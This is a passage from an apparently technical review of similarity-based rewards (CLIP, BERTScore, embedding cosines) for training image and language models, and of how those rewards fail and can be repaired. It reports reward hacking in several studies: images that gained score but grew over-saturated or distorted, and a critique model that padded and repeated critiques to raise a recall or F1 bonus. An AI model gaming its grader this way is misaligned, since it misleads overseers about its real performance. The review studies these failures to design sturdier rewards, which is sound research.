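Photo editing provides the clearest example of plain CLIP similarity failing with images. In *FASTER*, Zhou, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to edit a single image to raise its CLIP score. When the request was to add sunglasses to a face, the score rose from 0.223 to 0.356, but no sunglasses appeared. They then added a term based on how the image generator's predictions differed between the original description and the requested one. This produced visible sunglasses, with a CLIP score of only 0.271.

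The correct edit scored lower than the failed one, so a more thorough search for high scores would not have helped. But this is only one image, and the method follows the gradient of the score directly, which may make it easier to find odd patterns that raise the score than it would be for a generator that only tries images and receives rewards.

*Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports better results with the same score. Its method steers each image towards a high reward during generation, without retraining the generator. When the reward was CLIPScore, the method also got the highest VQAScore of the methods compared, on all three generators tested. VQAScore uses a model that answers questions about images, so the improvement extended beyond CLIP's own measure.

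Unlike those two methods, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) trained the generator itself in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, with CLIP similarity as the only reward. Training with GRPO raised the average cosine similarity from 0.225 to 0.334 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 0.228 to 0.301 for the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. For these runs they report only the score they optimised, so we can't tell whether the images matched their prompts better. They also switched off classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that strengthens the prompt's influence. The starting scores may therefore be unusually low, and part of the gain may come from training making up for the missing guidance.

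*Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025) compared plain CLIP as a reward with PickScore and HPSv2.1, two scorers trained on human preferences. All three made images more realistic and detailed, but the improvement from plain CLIP was limited, probably because a dull image can still match its caption. None led to visible reward hacking with the paper's training method.

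### Scores that rise while images get worse

Scorers fitted to human preferences have produced more dramatic failures. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang and colleagues trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2. The score kept rising, but around step 160 the images became severely over-saturated. When they used UnifiedReward, a large multimodal model that rates images, the generator drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. UnifiedReward isn't a CLIP score, so embedding similarity can't explain that drift.

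Other automatic metrics did little to help detect the problem. PickScore, ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor all gave the HPSv2-trained model slightly higher scores than the original. These metrics were also trained on human judgments of images, so they may share some of HPSv2's biases.

Wang and colleagues attribute the deterioration in image quality to scores that are very close together, because GRPO's normalisation enlarges the tiny gaps between them. HPSv2's scores were closer together than UnifiedReward's, and images deteriorated sooner in training with HPSv2, which fits this explanation. But the two scorers differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only weak support.

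Their remedy replaces scores with win rates. A judge model compares every pair of images in a group of $G$, and image $i$ gets the reward

$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \ne i} \mathbb{1}[\,x_i \text{ preferred to } x_j\,]$$

which is the share of its comparisons that it wins.

They argue that win rates avoid the problem of compressed scores by spreading the rewards out. This can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO normalises the win rates too. The four images in the earlier group had cosines from 0.311 to 0.316. If a judge ranks them in the same order, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, about as large as those from the raw scores. But with win rates, an image gets no extra reward for beating the others by a wider margin, which may reduce the incentive to make colours ever more vivid.

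The judge also matters. The full method uses a model that compares images directly, whereas the earlier runs scored each image separately. To separate the effects of the two changes, Wang and colleagues also computed win rates from UnifiedReward's ordinary scores. They tested the results on GenEval, which checks objects, counts, colours and positions, and on their own UniGenBench, where Gemini 2.5 Pro checks whether images meet each requirement in 600 prompts.

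| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 62.9 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 |
| Win rates from those scores | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.5 | 70.5 |

Switching to win rates greatly reduced the drift toward dark images but raised scores by less than a point on either test. Most of the improvement in following prompts came from the pairwise judge, which increased the time spent computing rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per training step with groups of eight.

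### What people thought of the results

In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) had twelve expert raters compare images from Stable Diffusion 3 before and after training with Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for this kind of generator. Three raters judged each pair on aesthetics, match with the prompt, and quality, which covered realism, coherent structure and freedom from distortions.

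Training an image generator on PickScore raised its average PickScore from 21.70 to 22.82, but raters found its images lower in quality than those of the model before this training. Another run rewarded the generator for text that recognition software could read in the image. Text accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.91, while both aesthetics and quality fell. This second reward, which doesn't use embedding similarity, was misspecified because it didn't measure how the rest of the image looked.

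Mao and colleagues noticed that PickScore gave low scores to many high-quality reference images. Whenever the generator's average score exceeded the references' average, they retrained part of PickScore to distinguish generated images from references. The generator then reached nearly the same PickScore as before, 22.78, and raters preferred its image quality to that of the ordinary Flow-GRPO version 70% of the time. Its images still tended to have better aesthetics but lower quality than those from the original Stable Diffusion 3.

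The same study also tested a similarity reward that uses no text, the cosine between embeddings of the generated image and a reference image from DINO, a model trained only on images. It compared this reward with a small classifier on top of DINO that learned to distinguish reference images from generated ones. Raters preferred the generator trained with the classifier 66.3% of the time for quality and 75.2% for aesthetics. The same encoder can therefore support a much better reward than its cosine, although the classifier also had the advantages of learning as the generator changed and taking in separate patches of the image as input as well as the whole.

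### Distorted objects under every reward

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of reward on the same generator, Janus-Pro. HPS is a CLIP scorer fitted to preferences. Grounding DINO, which is not the DINO embedding model, is an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present. The third reward, which the paper calls ORM, comes from a multimodal model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. The paper also tested HPS combined with the detector. None of the runs used plain CLIP similarity.

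Training on HPS led to vivid, over-saturated colours and lower scores for objects and meaning, and the run began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. The detector and ORM rewards led to simple scenes centred on the requested objects, with less variety and realism. Liang and colleagues saw much the same when they trained on GenEval, with images that often showed the right objects against almost no background.

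All the rewards also let through distorted objects, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one visibly distorted one. HPS scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs and the distorted one higher in 94, which is close to chance. The detector and ORM mostly missed the distortions, giving both images the same score in 143 and 149 pairs respectively. When they gave different scores, the clean image scored higher about three times out of four.

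These errors have little to do with whether a reward uses embeddings. "A photo of a cow" doesn't mention that the cow should have four legs, so a scorer can judge the match with the text correctly and still miss the fifth one. Hong and colleagues therefore added a separate reward for the absence of distortions, ArtifactReward. It asks a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters whether an image has unrealistic artifacts, and its score is

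$$R = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

where $p_{\text{yes}}$ and $p_{\text{no}}$ are the probabilities of the two answers. They used about 200 labelled images to improve the wording of the question automatically, without changing the model's weights. ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 pairs.

They then tested the trained generators on WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o rates images. The table shows the WISE realism scores for a small and a large version of Janus-Pro.

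| Training reward | 1B model | 1B, with ArtifactReward | 7B model | 7B, with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | – | 0.55 | – |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| ORM | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

ArtifactReward improved realism in every case but often lowered aesthetic scores somewhat, because the colours were less vivid. Training on HPS alone improved the small generator's realism, aesthetics and consistency with the prompt, despite the distortions, but it lowered the large generator's realism and consistency. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, which requires the trained model to do worse than the original, only the large generator's result counts as reward hacking on this benchmark. A weak generator may have so much room for improvement that even a flawed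 reward helps.

### Missed distinctions or a taste for a certain look?

Over-saturated colours and repeated styles come from a scorer's bias towards certain looks, while wrong counts and colours on the wrong objects come from distinctions it misses. Wang and colleagues' results for HPSv2 help to separate these two kinds of problem, because they tested the trained generator on GenEval and T2I-CompBench, another test of prompts with several requirements.

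| Skill and test | FLUX.1-dev | Trained on HPSv2 | Trained on HPSv2 and CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting (GenEval) | 71.6 | 62.8 | 71.8 |
| Counting (T2I-CompBench) | 61.9 | 56.3 | 61.6 |
| Attribute binding (GenEval) | 42.3 | 34.8 | 40.8 |
| Colour (T2I-CompBench) | 77.3 | 78.2 | 78.4 |
| Shape (T2I-CompBench) | 48.3 | 51.6 | 53.2 |
| Position (GenEval) | 18.5 | 21.0 | 19.0 |
| Position in 2D (T2I-CompBench) | 28.0 | 22.1 | 26.9 |

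After HPSv2 training, only counting got worse on both GenEval and T2I-CompBench. Attribute binding got worse on GenEval, but colour and shape improved on T2I-CompBench, and the two tests gave conflicting results for position. The training therefore did not damage every kind of composition.

FLUX.1-dev could already count fairly well, so training with HPSv2 only had to preserve that ability. Counting probably got worse only because two causes combined. HPSv2 rewards vivid images, which pushed the generator to change, and its score barely responds to an extra object, so it did not penalise the counting mistakes that came with the change. The reward for vivid images can also make the generator break an explicit instruction. On UniGenBench, the success rate for producing the style named in the prompt fell from 83.9% to 75.2% with HPSv2.

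Adding plain CLIP similarity to the reward reversed most of these losses and brought the style score to 84.9%. *DanceGRPO* (2025) also found that adding a CLIP score to an HPS reward made images look more natural, although it lowered their HPS score. *TextCraftor* (2024) found that training on PickScore or an aesthetic score alone made the generator produce one favoured kind of image, and that a CLIP constraint prevented this.

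So plain similarity doesn't seem to cause over-saturation and can even counteract it. Some of the benefit may come from giving the preference score less influence, which adding any other reward would do. Training without the CLIP score and with a lower weight on HPSv2 would test this. Rewarding the CLIP score also doesn't always have much effect. *AR-GRPO* (2025) rewarded both scores, and HPSv2 rose during training while the CLIP score stayed roughly flat.

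Wang and colleagues found that combining HPSv2 with CLIP reduced the over-saturation without eliminating it. Liang and colleagues found that adding a preference score restored some of the backgrounds missing after GenEval training, but that the shortcuts could still dominate with enough training. A KL penalty slowed training, but once the reward reached the same level, the images had much the same faults.

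### Does CLIPScore agree with people on compositional prompts?

CLIPScore's agreement with people on ordinary prompts is weak evidence of how well it handles prompts that depend on counting, binding or position. In the earlier tests of HPSv2 and PickScore, it agreed with people 57% to 65% of the time, but those people often chose images for their looks, so these figures don't measure how often it was wrong about the content.

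Koishigarina and colleagues' test of binding gives a better idea of how often CLIP agrees with people about which colour belongs to which object. CLIP chose the true caption over one with swapped colours 58% of the time on pictures of simple shapes. Anyone with normal colour vision would nearly always choose the true caption, so CLIP's agreement with people on such pairs can't be much higher than 58%. However, the pictures were synthetic, and the task was to choose a caption for an image rather than an image for a prompt.

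Fitting CLIP to human preferences doesn't necessarily fix this. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), a benchmark of faithfulness to prompts, describes PickScore as tracking aesthetic appeal far more than detailed faithfulness. It attributes this to annotators making one overall choice and to CLIP's separate encoders handling composition poorly. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, also argue that scorers built on CLIP are limited by what it can represent, and report that rewards based on vision-language models are more accurate.

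Wang and colleagues measured how often one such model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agrees with people when it checks a single requirement at a time. Five people judged 400 pairs of an image and a requirement. The model agreed with the majority on 84% of the pairs about attributes, 83% about layout and 80% about relationships. Each kind had only 40 pairs, so these percentages could easily be off by ten points. Wang and colleagues did not run CLIPScore on the same pairs, so the two can't be compared directly.

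## What happens when language models are trained or graded by similarity to a reference text?

Many language tasks have no answer that a program can check, so designers score an output by its similarity to a reference text someone has already written. The score can be misleading if the similarity measure misses a difference in meaning, or if the reference is a poor one to copy.

BERTScore's underlying models learned to predict missing words, so words that fit the same gaps tend to get similar embeddings. For example, "hot" and "cold" can both complete "the soup is too ...", and almost any city can complete "the train leaves for ...". BERTScore may therefore miss differences between opposites, numbers or names. It may also miss negation, where a single "not" can be the only token without a good match. This tendency is not a fixed limit, as Alhamoud and colleagues showed for negation.

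Counting shared words avoids some of these errors and makes others. If two texts have $m$ and $n$ words and share $c$ of them, the word-level $F_1$ is

$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{m+n}$$

The table compares four texts with "Plan a weekend in New York City", ignoring articles and punctuation.

| Text | Word-level F1 |
|---|---|
| Plan two days in New York City | 0.77 |
| Plan a weekend in Los Angeles | 0.55 |
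| Suggest things to do in NYC this weekend | 0.29 |
| Don't plan a weekend in New York City | 0.92 |

Word overlap penalizes the wrong city, but it penalizes a reasonable rewording more and the negation hardly at all. It also treats 20 as no closer to 21 than to 2,000.

### Word overlap against embeddings

In *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of measure inside a reward called FLIP. A small language model reads a response and guesses the instruction that produced it. The reward is the similarity between the guess and the real instruction, so an off-topic response should lead to a wrong guess and a low reward. They tested FLIP on RewardBench2, where a scorer picks the best of four responses and choosing at random gives 25%. The figures are averages over four Qwen3 models, the largest with 8 billion parameters.

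| Measure of similarity between instructions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Word-level F1 | 37.4% |
| BERTScore | 36.1% |
| ROUGE-L (longest shared sequence of words) | 35.2% |
| BLEU | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, asked for a similarity score | 31.8% |
| Cosine of RoBERTa-Large embeddings | 27.7% |

Wang, Brahman and colleagues use examples to explain why word overlap did better. "New York City" and "Los Angeles" have similar embeddings but are different places. In another example, "List three causes of the French Revolution" is paired with a request for an overview that focuses on the causes, which is a different task on the same topic. The word-level $F_1$ for this pair is 0.53, while they expect BERTScore to stay high. They based these explanations on reading through cases and don't report a measured embedding similarity for either pair.

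FLIP's lead over BERTScore is small. BERTScore was slightly ahead with one of the four models, and FLIP's accuracy typically varies by about 2 points from run to run. The cosine between whole-text embeddings did much worse, barely above chance. But RoBERTa-Large was also trained to fill in missing words, so Steck and colleagues' warning about arbitrary cosines may apply to it. An encoder trained on matching sentences might have done better. The errors also aren't broken down by type, so we can't tell how many came from names and how many from numbers or negation.

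The same experiments show that the choice of text to compare matters. Wang, Brahman and colleagues tried skipping the guess and measuring word overlap between the instruction and the response itself. On one benchmark, picking the best of 16 responses this way lowered the quality score from 30.0 to 24.7, whereas picking with FLIP raised it to 31.5. A response can share many words with an instruction by repeating it without answering it.

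### Training long answers on BERTScore

FLIP's comparison concerns short instructions. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained models to write long answers, using references that averaged 185 words. They ran GRPO on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, using four rewards and about 29,500 prompts. The prompts came from ELI5, a Reddit forum for simple explanations; Alpaca, a set of instructions answered by an older OpenAI model; and LongForm, which pairs existing documents with instructions that could have produced them.

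Two of the rewards were ROUGE-L and BERTScore. The third was a general reward model with 3 billion parameters, which judges an answer without a reference. The fourth was their own scorer, PrefBERT, which has only 150 million parameters. It reads the reference and the answer together as a single input. If $h$ is the resulting embedding of the pair, its score is

$$\hat{r} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

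where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues fitted it to about 19,000 ratings of answers on a scale from 1 to 5.

GPT-4 then graded the trained models' answers from 1 to 5, and four of the researchers graded answers from the 3B models without seeing the models' names. The table gives the share of answers that scored at least 4. Its last row is for ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to imitate the references word by word.

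| Training | 1.5B, GPT-4 | 3B, GPT-4 | 3B, people | Words per answer, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.87% | 53.22% | 37.80% | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 8.79% | 40.74% | 41.66% | 182 |
| BERTScore | 6.50% | 47.89% | 41.46% | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 65.37% | 70.70% | 51.0% | 258 |
| General reward model | 65.73% | 71.55% | 31.7% | 710 |
| Imitating the references | 14.64% | 14.14% | 13.41% | 146 |

By GPT-4's grades, training on BERTScore severely damaged the small model and slightly damaged the larger one. Human graders saw no damage to the larger model and gave it a few more high grades than the untrained model. That difference is at most five or six answers on a sample of 150 prompts, too few to show an improvement. Only GPT-4 graded the 1.5B models, so no human grades confirm the most dramatic result in the table.

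### What else could explain the fall?

The references are a likely cause of the poor results. Training the 3B model to imitate them word by word worked even worse than training it on BERTScore, which suggests that many were not worth imitating. Li and colleagues attribute the poor results of imitation to the casual and sometimes inaccurate Reddit answers. If the reference is a two-line joke or a half-remembered fact, even a perfect similarity measure would pull the model toward it. The reward would then be misspecified even if the embeddings had no flaws.

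Splitting GPT-4's grades for the 1.5B model by source gives a way to check this.

| Training, 1.5B model | ELI5 | LongForm | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.16% | 10.25% | 47.38% |
| BERTScore | 0.90% | 0.42% | 17.39% |
| Imitating the references | 2.63% | 1.67% | 37.93% |

Both kinds of training nearly eliminated good grades on the Reddit questions, as one would expect if the references caused the drop. On Alpaca, where the references are tidier, the model lost about 9 points with imitation training and 30 with BERTScore training. So the references probably explain much of the drop, but something about BERTScore training did further harm on Alpaca. But all of these models trained on the three sources mixed together, so what they learned from Reddit could have affected their Alpaca answers.

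Models trained with PrefBERT as the reward improved, using the same references. PrefBERT had also been trained on ratings of answers, so it could reward an answer for being better than the reference. The comparison with BERTScore is hard to interpret because PrefBERT both processes the two texts together and was trained on ratings, and the experiment doesn't distinguish the effects of these differences. Testing a cosine between separate embeddings, fitted to the same 19,000 ratings, would have helped distinguish them.

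Another possible cause is bias in GPT-4's grading. Among the trained models, GPT-4 gave the highest grades to those trained with the general reward model, and the 3B version of these wrote 710 words per answer. People ranked that same 3B model second from last and complained that it rambled. Since GPT-4 favors long answers, it may have marked down the slightly shorter ones from the BERTScore models. Formatting may also matter. Headings, lists or similar markup appeared in 81% of the PrefBERT model's answers, compared with 29% for the untrained model and 24% for the BERTScore model. A difference of 14 words and a few lists can't plausibly explain a drop from 39% to 6.5%, but it might explain the 3B model's drop of 5 points.

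Li and colleagues suspect that the signal was too weak. During training of the 3B models, BERTScore rose by only 0.25 and ROUGE-L by 0.05, which they take as a sign of limited improvement. A weak signal would explain why the larger model's answers changed little, but it doesn't explain well why the 1.5B model lost five sixths of its good grades. GRPO's normalisation, here over groups of four answers, may have amplified a signal that was mostly noise.

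In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asked for three AI technologies to be categorised, and the BERTScore model wrote a generic definition of each. The paper's analysis faults this answer for not categorising anything, but the reference, from a much larger model, also gives only generic definitions. In another example, the prompt asked who a certain man was, in three sentences. The reference described a film actor, while the PrefBERT model described the founder of an online furniture shop. The analysis preferred the PrefBERT answer for its depth and structure. This is only one example, but it shows that replacing BERTScore with a learned scorer doesn't guarantee that the facts will match the reference.

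### When training doesn't raise the score

The quality of the reference is less of a problem when the task is to recover a particular text. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recover a passage from a hidden state, the list of numbers inside a language model after it has read the passage. The output should preserve what the passage said, so the passage is the right reference.

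The model wrote eight attempts for each passage. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trained it to make the attempt with the highest reward more likely relative to the one with the lowest. To measure how much content an attempt preserved, Qwen3-32B answered two questions using only the attempt, one about the gist of the passage and one about a detail, and then graded the answers against the original. A separate rule-based measure counted matching names and numbers.

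| Reward used to choose the pairs | BERTScore | Gist | Detail | Names and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 0.424 | 0.254 | 0.335 | 0.232 |
| BERTScore | 0.423 | 0.247 | 0.332 | not reported |
| Gist grade | 0.348 | 0.363 | 0.422 | 0.201 |
| Detail grade | 0.364 | 0.324 | 0.405 | 0.219 |

Training on BERTScore lowered the two measures of content by 0.007 and 0.003. These drops are smaller than the variation of about 0.01 that Zhao and colleagues found between random seeds with their main reward, so the training probably had no effect. It didn't raise BERTScore either, perhaps partly because the pairs were filtered so that the preferred attempt also matched the passage's names and numbers at least as well as the rejected one. The run is therefore a poor test of what happens when a model succeeds in maximising BERTScore. BERTScore training also stalled after a few steps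 in the translation experiment by Yan and colleagues.

The other rows seem to count more against BERTScore. Rewarding the gist raised both content grades substantially but lowered BERTScore by 0.076, so a designer choosing models by BERTScore would have rejected the one with the higher content grades. However, Qwen3-32B supplied both the gist rewards and the final grades, so the model may have learned to score well with that grader. The match in names and numbers, measured without a language model, also fell. Some of the drop in BERTScore may therefore reflect real losses, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

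### A case where embedding similarity worked

Embedding similarity did much better in a study of Tibetan, which has little training data. In *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) wanted to teach Qwen3-4B to translate between Tibetan and Chinese and to write Tibetan headlines. The "alignment tax" is the loss of existing abilities that often comes with such training.

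They began by fine-tuning the model on 5,000 examples, so that it could at least produce passable text. GRPO then continued on the remaining data, with the cosine between the output and the reference as the main reward. Their encoder was better suited to the job than BERTScore's. It started from a model with extra training in Tibetan, and they adapted it by contrastive training on Chinese and Tibetan sentence pairs, with each sentence's translation as the match. If $s$ is the cosine, the similarity part of the reward is

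$$R_{\text{sim}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s \le \tau \\[4pt] \dfrac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau} & \text{if } s > \tau \end{cases}$$

They set the threshold $\tau$ at the level of adequacy the model had reached after the first 5,000 examples, but don't report its value. If $\tau$ were 0.56, an output with a cosine of 0.72 would get a reward of 0.36, and one with a cosine of 0.50 would get zero. When every output in a group is above the threshold, GRPO's normalisation cancels the rescaling. The cut-off still matters, because the model gets no reward for slightly improving an output that stays below it.

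A second part of the reward, $R_{\text{lang}}$, is 1 if the output is in a single language and 0 if it mixes languages, which a simple program checks from the characters. The total reward is $1.5\,R_{\text{sim}} + R_{\text{lang}}$. The encoder's training on translation pairs gives a Tibetan sentence and its Chinese equivalent similar embeddings, so an output that switches to the wrong language halfway through can still have a high cosine similarity to the reference. Zhang, Liu and colleagues report that without the language check, the model often mixed languages in this way.

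| Task and measure | After 5,000 examples | Then similarity reward | Fine-tuning on all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, BLEU | 0.395 | 0.452 | 0.601 |
| Translation, embedding similarity | 0.559 | 0.716 | 0.828 |
| Headlines, ROUGE-L | 0.220 | 0.253 | 0.310 |
| Headlines, embedding similarity | 0.577 | 0.640 | 0.650 |

The similarity reward improved the model on both tasks. The gains in BLEU and ROUGE-L are more convincing because these measures count shared words and the reward did not. However, the model saw around 90,000 more translation examples during this stage, and fine-tuning on all the data, including these examples, worked much better. Fine-tuning even produced higher embedding similarity than training with the similarity reward.

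The case for the reward therefore rests on the harm done by fine-tuning and on a judge model's preferences. After translation training, the fine-tuned model averaged 41.8 on a Chinese reading test, compared with 47.0 for the model trained with the similarity reward. After headline training, the gap was under a point. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, comparing outputs without seeing the references, preferred the similarity-trained model's headlines by 51.2% to 35.1%, but preferred the fine-tuned model's translations by 59.2% to 33.5%.

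That split makes sense because a headline can be good in many ways, and a reward that accepts any wording with the right meaning allows that variety. Translations can vary less, so copying references closely does less harm. No Tibetan speakers graded the outputs, though, and the study doesn't establish how well GPT-5.2 reads Tibetan.

It is also unclear whether the similarity reward caused the smaller loss of Chinese. GRPO ran at a learning rate 40 times lower than fine-tuning and for one pass through the data instead of three. But both methods moved the model about equally far from the original on average, measured by KL divergence on Chinese passages, which is evidence that GRPO did not simply change the model less. Even so, reinforcement learning with a different reward might have preserved the model's Chinese just as well.

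Zhang, Liu and colleagues did try other rewards for translation, and compared the embedding similarity that each one reached.

| Reward for translation | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|
| Cosine and language check | 0.716 |
| BLEU and language check | 0.638 |
| BLEU, cosine and language check | 0.618 |
| BLEU and cosine, no language check | 0.231 |

The comparison is biased towards the cosine reward because the measure of success is close to it, and no run used the cosine alone. In the last row, similarity ended far below its starting value of 0.559, which is strange because similarity under that encoder should have stayed high if the model had exploited it by mixing languages. Either the final measurement used a different encoder or the training broke down in some other way. The language check was essential in both cases.

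The setup here had several advantages over Li and colleagues' training on BERTScore. The encoder had learned from matching sentences in the languages concerned. The outputs were short, and the translations had references that determined most of the meaning. Additions and omissions are both errors in translation, so it does little harm that cosine similarity can't weight them separately.

### A reward that ignored extras

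In other tasks the two kinds of error need different treatment, and a designer may be tempted to count only one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* while training models to compare two answers. Such a model critiques both answers and then picks the better one, so it has an even chance of being right by luck. In tests of existing models, many of the correct choices came with wrong or trivial critiques, so the researchers added a reward for critiques that matched human ones.

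This reward came from a large language model instead of embeddings. The model read both sets of critiques, extracted the separate points and counted the matches. These counts give precision and recall, which BERTScore also computes.

At first the reward was recall, which here means the share of people's points that the model also made. The model learned to produce too many critiques, which raised its reward but lowered its performance on benchmarks. If people made three points and the model makes 20 that include all three, recall is 1 but precision is only 0.15. This is the danger, described earlier, of a score that ignores extra points. It would arise whether the matches were found by embeddings, shared words or a careful human reader.

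A test on finished critiques would not have revealed the problem. Wang, Wang and colleagues had labelled 49 critiques as correct or incorrect and compared several ways of telling them apart. Recall was the most accurate, at 93.9%, when Gemini 2.5 Pro computed it over all points. With the cheaper GPT-5 mini and only the core points, recall and $F_1$ tied at 85.7%. The models that wrote these critiques had no incentive to pile up points, so ignoring extra points did not make recall less accurate.

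They switched to $F_1$ over the core points and gave the bonus only when $F_1$ exceeded 0.5 and the model had also picked the right answer. If there are three human points and the model matches all of them, it can still earn the bonus with up to eight critiques in total, which leaves some room for padding. With the new reward, the 7-billion-parameter model's published scores on seven benchmarks average 63.4%, up from 61.6% for the same model trained without the bonus.

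With longer training, the model learned to exploit $F_1$ too. It began repeating identical critiques, its responses grew very long, and it picked the right answer less often while the bonus kept rising. Repetition can raise $F_1$ if the language model that counts matches treats each copy as a new match. Suppose people made two points, and the model makes one of them along with three irrelevant ones. Its precision is 1/4, its recall is 1/2 and its $F_1$ is 0.33, which earns no bonus. Four more copies of the matching point would raise precision to 5/8 and $F_1$ to 0.56, which earns the bonus. Wang, Wang and colleagues therefore instructed the counting model to check for repeated arguments first.

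## Which changes restore the missing distinctions, and how can a reward be tested first?

The easiest repairs leave the encoder unchanged and add a reference to compare the goal with. An image's cosine similarity to "a humanoid robot kneeling" partly reflects its similarity to "a humanoid robot", and the robot is in every image. Only the kneeling should earn a reward, and a second sentence can help isolate it.

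### Giving the score a contrast

Rocamonde and colleagues call their version goal-baseline regularisation. It is the filter they used to teach the car to climb the mountain. Write $s$ for the embedding of the image, $g$ for that of the goal sentence and $b$ for that of a neutral baseline, "a humanoid robot", all of length 1. If $L$ is the line through $b$ and $g$, the reward is

$$R(s) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|\,\alpha\,\text{proj}_L\, s + (1-\alpha)\,s - g\,\big\|^2$$

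where $\text{proj}_L\, s$ is the point on the line closest to $s$. At $\alpha = 0$ this is the ordinary cosine. At $\alpha = 1$ only the position along the line counts. If that position is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the goal, a little algebra gives

$$x = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{s \cdot g - s \cdot b}{2\,(1 - b \cdot g)}$$

so the reward depends on how much more the image resembles the goal sentence than the baseline. Lighting that raises both cosines equally cancels out. For values of $\alpha$ in between, the squared distance from the line counts at $(1-\alpha)^2$ of its full weight, which is a quarter at $\alpha = 0.5$. This works much like the attention weights in Nosofsky's models, except that the designer sets them by writing two sentences.

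On the kneeling task, the filter brought the reward closer to human labels, especially with the smaller CLIP models. It is unclear whether the filter improves the robot's behavior, because the robot already knelt in every episode without it and the success rates for all eight poses come from the unfiltered reward. Rocamonde and colleagues warn that the line may not capture everything relevant, and most intermediate values of $\alpha$ worked better than 0 or 1. If the baseline is "take a pill" and the goal is "take the red pill", the line may represent little more than redness, and a red cup could score well at $\alpha = 1$.

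A list of rival goals gives a more specific contrast. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, turn CLIP's cosines into a probability that the image shows goal $l$ and not one of the others:

$$p_l = \frac{\exp(s \cdot t_l / \tau)}{\sum_{l'} \exp(s \cdot t_{l'} / \tau)}$$

Here $t_l$ is the embedding of goal $l$, and the agent earns 1 if $p_l$ exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose a picture of a blue pill has a cosine of 0.30 with "a red pill", 0.31 with "a blue pill" and 0.20 with "a bicycle", and $\tau = 0.01$. If "a bicycle" is the only alternative, "a red pill" gets a probability of 0.99995 and the agent earns the reward. Adding "a blue pill" to the list lowers that probability to 0.27.

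In Baumli and colleagues' experiments, the rivals were other goals that the agent could achieve in the same environment, which made the list more likely to include near misses. The agents had to find and move objects in a simulated house or open apps on an emulated phone. True success rose along with the reward, and the researchers saw no reward hacking within their training budget, though longer training might have produced some. For the phone tasks, describing the end state as "Screenshot of [app] on Android" worked better than "Open [app]", probably because captions describe what a picture shows.

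This reward can be high even when no description on the list fits the picture, because the probabilities always add up to 1. For example, if a picture of a bare wall has cosines of 0.15 with the goal and 0.12 and 0.10 with two rivals, the goal gets a probability of 0.95. Adding a neutral description such as "an empty room" to the list would help.

For text, the contrast can be a typical answer. Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Explanations*, trained a language model to explain the answers to Italian medical-school entrance questions. The main part of the reward was

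$$R_{\text{sim}} = 4\,\big[\cos(v_{\text{gen}}, v_{\text{gt}}) - \cos(v_{\text{gen}}, v_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

where $v_{\text{gen}}$ is the embedding of the model's explanation, $v_{\text{gt}}$ that of a tutor's explanation, and $v_{\text{ref}}$ the average embedding of random texts from the dataset. Unlike BERTScore's constant baseline, this one differs from one explanation to the next, so an explanation loses reward for sounding like explanations in general.

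Three language models then compared explanations from differently trained models, and Pappone and colleagues converted the results into Elo ratings. The model trained on this reward reached 1554, compared with 1507 for one trained on ROUGE-L, 1481 for one trained on a language model's grades, and 1467 for the starting model. Its 47-point lead over the ROUGE-L model corresponds to winning about 57% of comparisons between the two. No variant left out the subtraction, so the results support the reward as a whole but don't show that the contrast helped. Pappone and colleagues acknowledge that a model could still find ways to game the reward.

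All three methods supply a set of alternatives that makes some features useful and others irrelevant. Tversky thought people take this set from the list of options. Born and colleagues' context-sensitive model instead learns feature weights from data. A contrast can only bring out what the encoder already records, and it doesn't address mistakes the designer didn't think to name.

### Harder negatives

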